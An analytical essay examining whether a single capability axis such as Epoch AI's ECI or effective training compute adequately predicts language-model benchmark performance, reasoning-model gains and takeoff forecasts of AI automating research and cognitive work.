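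*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) makes a similar point using network psychometrics, which explains correlations between tests by direct links between abilities. Such a network can produce the same correlations as a single hidden factor, so even if a single-factor model fits well, that doesn't show that the factor causes the scores. The chain that Jin and colleagues propose is a small network of this kind.

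### Capability has no natural unit

Lewis mainly argues that we lack an interval scale for capability, one on which a step of a given size always means the same amount of improvement. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C. A model that is better than another on many benchmarks is probably more capable, but the scores don't determine how much more.

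The ECI converts scores into capability units, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the size of each step depends on its sigmoid equation. For a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve would give different steps. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with limits at both ends, which fitted the data as well as the sigmoid (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

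We can also change the spacing between models on the ECI scale without changing any predicted score, by replacing every capability C and difficulty D with e^C and e^D and taking their logarithms before applying the sigmoid. No benchmark result could therefore favor either scale. But three models at 1, 2 and 3 on the original scale move to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first.

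The same ambiguity explains why popular charts of AI progress look so different. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line. Time horizons from METR, a group that tests AI models, rise exponentially, so their logarithm also rises roughly in a straight line. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that increase would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings.

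Lewis acknowledges that the choice of curve has little effect on the ECI's broad trend. He is more concerned about changes in the mix of benchmarks. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, appeared at about the same time. The faster rise in the ECI since mid-2024 could therefore partly reflect a shift in what the index measures toward the new models' strengths. He considers the evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would also fit it.

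The choice of units also affects whether the first factor looks like one ability or many. Kearns's largest factor shrank from 72% to 41% when he replaced percentages with logits, although the models and their answers were the same. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they use only the order of the models.

The adjusted single-axis claim mostly survives the objection. A compute multiplier depends on when two models are equally capable, and stretching the capability scale doesn't change that. If one family's curve is a copy of another's, shifted along the compute axis, it remains a shifted copy on any scale that keeps the models in order. Claims about slopes depend more on the choice of scale. On MMLU-Pro logits, ten times the compute adds less among large models than among small ones, but another scale could reverse that finding. Lewis similarly notes that although effective compute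 has a real unit and meaningful ratios, a model with ten times the effective compute of another isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side. These methods avoid arbitrary units but give up the continuous scale that forecasters need to extrapolate.

### What predictive success can establish

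A measure can be useful without a natural unit or a single cause behind it, as long as it predicts things people care about. One reader of Lewis's post on LessWrong, a discussion site, defended the ECI on these grounds, citing a correlation of 0.85 with the time horizons that METR measures on its own set of tasks. When Ho and colleagues predicted time horizons from one benchmark at a time, the median R² was 0.62, lower than with the combined scale. A few single benchmarks did better, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so chance could explain their advantage.

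Lewis agreed that such correlations partly validate the index. They suggest that a model with a higher score will do better elsewhere, but they don't show how much better. The trend over time also inflates these correlations, as it does those between benchmarks.

A method that uses many dimensions can also predict performance well. The ADeLe Team rates tasks on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and uses a model's results to estimate its level on each. For 15 models, the method predicted which questions on unfamiliar tasks they would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the first 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. But experts defined the scales, so having 18 of them doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities.

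If the first factor is one ability, a high general score should predict success even on tasks that developers have not prepared for. If it is many abilities that rise together because developers chose to improve them all, the score should predict success only on the kinds of work they chose, and it would become a worse predictor if their priorities changed. Most existing tests can't distinguish between these explanations because their tasks are similar to things that developers already train for.

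In the contingent world, more compute brings general improvement only if developers also supply suitable training data for each skill. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many skills they can cover this way. But if little carries over between skills, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and broad progress would continue only while they kept investing.

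## Does the relation hold for reasoning models and closed frontier models?

The evidence linking capability to training compute comes mostly from models that have published parameter and token counts and that answer without reasoning at length first. Frontier models, the most capable ones, now reason at length, and few of their developers disclose how much compute they used for training. Researchers can rank these models against each other fairly well but can't easily check where they fall on a compute axis.

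### What the usual count misses

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) left training compute out of its forecast inputs because it was no longer public for most frontier models. Closed developers also release few models trained with little compute, so even accurate figures would cover too narrow a range of compute within each family to estimate a slope well.

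For reasoning models, the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens usually omits some of the training compute. Developers first train these models on text, then have them attempt many problems in a reinforcement-learning stage, but the published token count usually covers only the text.

The missing amount could be small or very large. Writing one token of an attempt takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. For a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model also writes and learns from 1 trillion tokens of attempts, the true total is 9% higher, and with 10 trillion tokens it is 89% higher.

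Adding the two amounts together wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model by more or less than one spent on text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes ECI scores for several models that share a base but had different training afterwards:

| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 140.4 | 136.4 to 142.4 |
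| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.5 to 146.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 139.3 | 133.6 to 141.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 145.3 | 142.0 to 147.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 136.5 | 131.6 to 139.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 141.7 | 138.4 to 143.3 |

In each pair, the reasoning version scores about five or six points higher, although both versions used nearly the same training compute by the usual count. At the average Llama slope, that gain corresponds to a three- to fourfold increase in compute. Some of the gain may come from other improvements, since each reasoning version came out two to four months after its partner. The intervals for the DeepSeek pair also overlap slightly.

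### One trained model, several scores

Many developers now let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. This setting can change a model's scores a lot without changing its parameters or training compute.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or sorting a list. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The table gives the share of single tries that were right and a much stricter score, the chance that a model gets all 16 tries at a group right, with four tries for each variant.

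| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0% → 93.4% | 65.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 89.3% → 91.2% | 61.1% → 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 86.8% → 85.8% |

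The arrows run from the low setting to the highest one tested. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the single-try score rises by 1.06 on the logit scale. If scores on this test rose with training compute as quickly as MMLU-Pro scores do, the same gain at the low setting would take about 22 times the training compute. The slope for this test is unknown and could be quite different, but the gain is clearly not negligible.

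The effort setting also affects comparisons between models. At low effort, Opus 5.5 beats Sonnet 5.5 by ten points on a single try, but at maximum effort they are level. Estimates of how efficiently Anthropic trained the two models would therefore differ between settings, even with perfect figures for their training compute.

We can't keep a single axis here by adding reasoning compute to training compute at some exchange rate, because the benefit of a given increase in reasoning differs too much between models. Gemini 4 Neon used 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting and gained nothing, while GPT-6.2 Astra used 15 times as many and improved considerably. The return also shrinks quickly. With no reasoning tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a 16-try score of 8%. About 1,000 tokens per answer raised that to 37%, and about 3,500 raised it only to 45%. Returns might last longer on harder problems,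 since these questions need little reasoning.

Like reasoning, a better scaffold can raise a model's score at fixed training compute. A scaffold is the software that supplies an agent's tools and instructions. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model got 62%.

### How studies treat reasoning models

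Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, out of the regression behind their developer multipliers. Their data don't include the compute a model uses while it reasons, so these models would have looked too efficient. Adding the ten to the other 809 models didn't change the shares of variation due to compute, period and developer, which is unsurprising given how few they are. With the ten included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest source.

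Burnham included reasoning models in the analysis that found "Claudiness" and used each model's best setting. Zhu gave every setting its own row, so one model could appear several times. The ECI table mostly has one row per model, often at a high setting such as "GPT-5 (high)" or "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)".

Scoring each model at its best reasoning setting shows the most it can do. On a chart of capability against training compute, however, gains that partly come from reasoning then look like gains from training alone. Giving each setting its own row avoids that mistake, although it produces several capability values for the same training compute. Leaving reasoning models out keeps the compute figures comparable, but the results then don't cover the models that matter most for current forecasts. A fair test of the single-axis claims would compare families at matched amounts of reasoning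 and include reinforcement learning in total training compute, but outsiders don't have the figures to do that for closed models.

### Does more reasoning improve every ability?

Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning helps much more with text than with images. Reasoning may therefore change a model's mix of abilities differently than training compute does. The table uses the strict 16-try score, and the averages cover 18 models.

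| Type of question | Average gain, in points | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 23 | 55% → 98% | 57% → 98% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 63% → 84% | 89% → 89% |
| Spatial relations and positions | 15 | 68% → 73% | 72% → 90% |
| Visual perception | 4 | 67% → 70% | 84% → 90% |

A ceiling effect doesn't explain the low gain on vision. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon had more room to improve on vision than GPT-6.2 Astra had on spatial questions, yet Carbon gained only 3 points and Astra gained 18. Eight of the 18 models did worse on vision with more reasoning, some only slightly. Gains varied even more between individual question types, averaging 30 points for logical deduction and 2 for counting objects.

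Changing the reasoning effort can reverse a model's profile of strengths. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at vision than at mathematics and procedures, but at its highest setting, with the same parameters, it is better at mathematics than at vision. To treat extra reasoning as a compute multiplier, we would need a large multiplier for mathematics and one close to 1 for vision.

New versions of a model, by contrast, often improved a lot on vision. At the highest setting, the vision score rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2. The changes between versions improved visual perception, which longer reasoning mostly didn't. This fits the idea that a model can reason only about what it has perceived, so thinking longer doesn't help if it has miscounted the objects in an image.

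Results from this one test may not generalise far. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the models had no tools, so they couldn't zoom in on part of an image. The strict score also magnifies small changes. If tries were independent, raising single-try accuracy from 98% to 99% would raise the chance of getting all 16 right from 72% to 85%. But this applies to vision too, so it doesn't explain why vision gained so little.

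### Forecasting without training compute

When compute figures are missing, forecasters need another way to predict benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues compared four predictors using 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They fitted curves to earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The typical error was 6.8 points with PC-1, 8.0 with Elo ratings, 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date. The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and pick the better one. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out when they calculated PC-1 so that it wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

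Like other observational measures, PC-1 and Elo scores can only be measured on a finished model, so a forecaster must first predict the score from something known in advance. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested complete forecasts that start from training compute or release date, this time measuring errors only on models that were at the frontier when released.

| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | By way of PC-1 | By way of Elo |
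|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

Forecasts based on the date are the most accurate because frontier models gain compute and better methods at the same time, and the date tracks both. Training compute doesn't capture the better methods, and the count used here also leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning and reasoning. But I would put little weight on the exact ranking of the forecasts, because very few models are at the frontier at any time and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

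Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecast on release date and Elo, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating but many lacked some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. They predicted January 2026 results on three tests of agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 is the expert baseline).

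| Test | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, six points below the forecast for the best scaffolds in January 2026. That is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead without compute data. But it is only one benchmark, and the forecast intervals were wide enough to include large errors. For example, the 95% interval for when agents would reach the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

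All six benchmarks in the comparison are ordinary question sets, so it doesn't show that PC-1 predicts agent performance better than Elo or compute. Ruan and colleagues predicted agent scores from principal components, but with only one or two models held out.

### The 2024 acceleration

Forecasts from release dates depend on a steady trend, but the trend in the ECI seems to have changed. Ho and colleagues fitted two line segments to the scores of frontier models, and the best fit placed the change in slope at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports an increase from about 8 points a year to about 15 on the public scale.

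The evidence for an acceleration is shaky. When Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The change in the real data also fell just short of their twofold threshold. The older part of the trend is uncertain too, since few of the early models have many benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing because it tests several trends on data that weren't used to fit them. It covers the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on all but WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

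One difficulty is that o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, raises the same problem for time horizons. Its fit puts the change in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. Epoch AI dates that change to October 2024, so these dates aren't precise.

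A sudden jump could explain part of the mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI of 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-preview reached 135.2 twelve weeks later. The old trend would have added less than 2 points in that time, so o1-preview was more than 3 points above the trend. A fit made of two connected line segments can't jump, so its slope increases before the jump instead. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a 3-point jump in September would move the apparent break back by 3/(15 − 8) years, or about five months, to April.

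We can't infer from the acceleration how capability depends on compute, because the ECI contains no compute data, but we can ask whether faster growth in training compute could have caused it. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, the average slope of the three Llama generations implies a gain of 0.27 units of capability a year, which is most of the earlier trend but less than half of the later one. For compute alone to explain the change, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 37-fold a year, or about 27-fold using the steepest Llama slope. None of those Llama models is a reasoning model, so the slope may not apply, but compute alone could explain the change only if the true slope were much steeper.

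So something other than the usual compute count probably drove most of the acceleration. Epoch AI lists three changes that arrived within a few months: more reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of answering, and models that write out their reasoning. Their effects are hard to separate. The acceleration is also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, perhaps because models there get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike in most recent reinforcement learning. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone unnoticed.

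The faster pace may not last. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Popst suggests that developers are scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold in the first year and 25-fold in the second. If its share stays at 50% after that, it grows only fivefold a year, like the total, so extending the trend from the first two years would overestimate growth in the third.

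## What does this change in forecasts that turn compute into automation?

Takeoff models forecast how quickly AI will go from doing a small share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Most of them rely on a single capability axis. Effective compute rises along a projected trend, and each level corresponds to a share of tasks that AI can do. As that share grows, AI does more of the research that improves algorithms, which speeds up the trend. An error in the axis can therefore grow during the forecast.

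### From effective compute to a share of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured capability as the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their workflows within a year. His best guess was that AI could do 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and 100% at 10^36, where one effective FLOP is equivalent to one FLOP with 2020 algorithms. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post on the same work, says that he interpolated between these points. If the interpolation is linear in log compute, each tenfold increase in effective FLOP would add 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI could do.

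Davidson thought a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude between the 20% and 100% points was plausible. One piece of evidence was that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others. He expected a wider gap for the economy because its tasks vary more "along many dimensions". He therefore allowed for extra dimensions by stretching the single axis, which delays the hardest tasks but keeps all tasks in a single order.

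Epoch AI's GATE is an economic model in which automation raises output and some of the output pays for more AI. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, gave the mapping as an equation:

share automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is effective training compute, adjusted upward for the benefit of longer reasoning. AI starts out able to do a share s of tasks. That share begins to rise when C reaches C₀, and it reaches 100% at T. If s is 10% and C is halfway between C₀ and T on a log scale, AI can do 55% of tasks.

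Erdil and colleagues acknowledged that tasks in GATE differ only in complexity, so the model does not distinguish manual from cognitive work or routine from non-routine work. They also warned that AI could reach automation thresholds earlier or later than a single index suggests, partly because some new methods reduce the compute needed for existing abilities while others create new abilities. In GATE, economic incentives can change when AI automates a task but not the order in which it automates tasks.

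METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only AI research and development. In its model, the share of this work that AI can do follows an S-curve in log effective compute, approaching 100% without reaching it. The model does not treat research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results, as a separate skill.

The steepness of METR's curve is an educated guess. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and on the same curves, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. METR calls the relation between effective compute and automation one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts.

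The AI Futures Project models coding and research taste separately. Both improve with effective compute, so within one simulation each level of coding skill corresponds to one level of research taste. This relationship can differ between simulations because AI's research taste at the point of full coding automation is uncertain. The model's output also includes milestones for general capability, but the project calls its translation from AI research skills to general ones very rough.

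Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the August 2026 version, in which the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve that passes 100% at a finite capability level. By default, their website shows capability as an ECI score, which they treat as linear in log effective compute. They fitted the line to the current score of 161 and the current growth rate of 15 points a year. A straight line can always be fitted to one level and one growth rate, so this calibration doesn't test whether the relation is linear. They say that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

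| Model | What the share covers | Relation to log effective compute | Skills modeled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by economic value | 20% at 10^32 FLOP, 100% at 10^36 | None, but research tasks have a lower threshold |
| GATE | Labor tasks | Straight line up to 100% | None |
| METR | AI research and development | S-curve that never reaches 100% | None |
| AI Futures Project | Coding for AI research | S-curve that passes 100% | Coding and research taste |

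### The link to time horizons

These mappings need evidence that a higher capability score means that AI can do more work. The factor literature provides one such link, which is between the ECI's underlying scale and METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, and used the other 40% for validation. They reported an R² of 0.85 and this formula, with the horizon in minutes:

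time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The general scale predicts time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. It predicted horizons better than GPQA Diamond scores did (an R² of 0.75). SWE-bench Verified scores predicted them less well than guessing the average would, even though the benchmark tests software work, as METR's tasks largely do.

The formula starts from capability, so predicting a time horizon from training compute first requires estimating capability from compute. At the average slope of the three Llama generations, ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by about four. The slopes of the individual generations give factors from 2.8 to 5.5. Ho and colleagues did not test this combined relation.

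METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work. The AI Futures Project describes the suite as a measure of coding time horizon, so the R² of 0.85 doesn't show that the ECI predicts performance in law, sales, management or laboratory science. This result supports the coding curve in the AI Futures model much more directly than it supports Davidson's curve for all cognitive tasks.

Even within software, the horizon depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take people years or decades but are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is only hours or days. How easy a task is to check therefore affects whether AI can do it, independently of how long the task is.

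Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now give more weight to coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It is unclear what time horizon would be enough to replace those engineers, and forecasters disagree about how quickly the horizon will grow. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and full coding automation at an uplift of 20. At that rate, (uplift − 1) would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

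Uplift reflects any skill that coding at these companies requires, including skills that benchmarks miss. If engineers have to spend hours correcting an AI model's poor judgment, uplift stays low even if the model scores well on tests. But uplift is hard to measure, and it doesn't show how soon AI could automate work outside software.

### An example with two factors

Suppose half of all tasks require a score of at least 2 on a general factor. The other half require that and a score of at least 1 on a second factor, which we can call agent skill.

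Model A scores 2.2 on the general factor and 0.4 on agent skill, so it can do half the tasks. Model B scores 2.0 and 1.1, so it can do all of them. No threshold on the general factor gives the right share for both models, because A scores higher on that factor and therefore passes any threshold that B passes.

Suppose A's developer keeps its recipe and adds compute. In this example, each tenfold increase adds 0.4 to the general factor and 0.2 to agent skill.

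| Training compute (FLOP) | General factor | Agent skill | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 10^26 (model A) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 10^27 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 10^28 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 10^29 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 100% |

Along this path, an agent skill of 1 always comes with a general factor of 3.4. A forecaster could replace the agent-skill requirement with a general-factor threshold of 3.4 and make no errors, even though the tasks require two abilities.

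The forecast is wrong if the developer switches to B's recipe. If B also used 10^26 FLOP, full automation would arrive with one-thousandth of the predicted compute. In METR's model, compute initially grows 2.6-fold and algorithms become five times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 2.7 years.

Calibrating on B causes the opposite error. A forecaster who saw B do every task with a general factor of 2.0 would expect A to do them too, but A's developer would need 1,000 times as much compute to do so with its existing recipe.

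### When one axis is good enough

A single capability axis works if every developer reaches the same combinations of abilities in the same order, even if some abilities improve faster than others and their relative rates change along the way. Differences in compute efficiency, including ones that grow with scale, then change when tasks are automated, but not their order.

A single capability axis can also work when only the best available model for each task matters. In the example, A's lack of agent skill doesn't hold back automation if companies can use B. Davidson noted that "AI that can do every cognitive task" could mean one general system or many narrow ones working together, and thought his model better fitted the many narrow systems. Training two specialized models of the same size instead of one doubles the compute, which is a small increase compared with a gap of four orders of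 magnitude.

But a group of specialists can't always replace a model with both abilities. Suppose one model has a general factor of 2.5 and an agent skill of 0.3, and another has 1.5 and 1.4. Neither can do a task that requires a general factor of 2 and an agent skill of 1, and using both helps only if people can divide the task into parts that need different abilities.

### When it misleads

Changes in training methods are already affecting the capability axis. Reasoning models improved especially quickly at work that computers can check, so a forecaster who set automation thresholds using earlier models might expect too much progress on other work. The forecaster could also expect too little progress if a new training method suddenly improves an ability that has held automation back.

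Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explicitly assumes that any task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation. For a particular recipe, more compute alone may never be enough. If A's recipe added nothing to agent skill, even an unlimited general factor would leave half the tasks undone until someone changed the recipe.

Comparisons between developers are another weak point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an analysis of ECI scores that puts Chinese AI about four months behind. If that were right, a Chinese developer would have had a model similar to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by August 2026. They think none did, and they suspect that the ECI underestimates the gap.

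The axis is least reliable for tasks unlike the benchmarks. Erdil and colleagues single out physical work, where AI has progressed more slowly and where adding digital workers may have quite different effects. Davidson said his model could forecast when AI might automate 30% of research and development, but not when it would become superhuman at persuasion or deception. A specific ability may correlate with general capability but still not emerge at a predictable point on the axis.

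A few unusual tasks can matter a lot near full automation. In METR's model, human researchers concentrate on what AI can't do, so automating a share f of the work multiplies the effective labor on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f). At 99% automation, that multiplier is 100. If 5% of tasks need an ability that lags behind, the multiplier can't exceed 20, however well AI does the other 95%. The difference would be smaller in models where AI's work on other tasks can partly make up for the tasks it can't do.

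Halstead thinks AI's "epistemics and alignment" could become the main obstacle to full coding automation if they improve more slowly than narrow technical skill. Today's uplift figures already include the effect of weaknesses in both, but the trend could slow if those weaknesses start to limit a larger share of the work.

### Why modelers still use one axis

Modelers keep a single axis mainly because they can measure and project it. To add a second, they would need to know how every developer's models move along it and how much of it each task in the economy needs, and nobody has those figures. Erdil and colleagues say the relation between methods that need less compute and new abilities is too poorly understood to model the two separately. Ho and colleagues make a similar case for the simplest model, since few people had tried combining benchmarks this way and even one number gave informative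 results.

More detail can also make a forecast less reliable. METR counts 33 parameters in an earlier version of the AI Futures model, compared with 8 in its own. Changing one of the 33, which controls how quickly time horizons accelerate, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Extra capability factors would add parameters that forecasters have to guess.

Compute-based forecasts have had some success. Erdil and colleagues point to Hans Moravec's 1976 estimate that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times as much processing power as computers did. Extrapolating the growth of computing power from there predicted comparable machine vision in about 2016, which they consider remarkably accurate. This supports using compute to predict broad progress, but it doesn't test whether compute can predict the order in which AI will automate different tasks.

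For coding, Kokotajlo found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date, which he takes as some reason for confidence in the forecast. The agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the inputs himself and, according to the update, existing views may have influenced such choices.

The errors measured on benchmarks are also small compared with the other uncertainties. Estimates of the compute needed for a particular benchmark score are often off by a factor of three when they rely on a single capability number, or about five months of growth at METR's initial rate. CodeLlama 7B's multipliers for programming and academic knowledge differed by a factor of 44, or about a year and a half. Davidson's range for the gap between 20% and 100% automation runs from 10-fold to 100-million-fold, or from less than a year to about seven years at the same rate. The width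 of that gap therefore matters more than the typical differences between benchmarks for a forecast of when AI will do most cognitive work. But the errors could be much larger on tasks unlike the benchmarks.

The latest AI Futures forecast draws on more direct evidence about AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That forecast can use an estimate of acceleration at one company without a general capability scale, but forecasting when the same AI could do most other cognitive work still requires a way to translate research ability into other skills.
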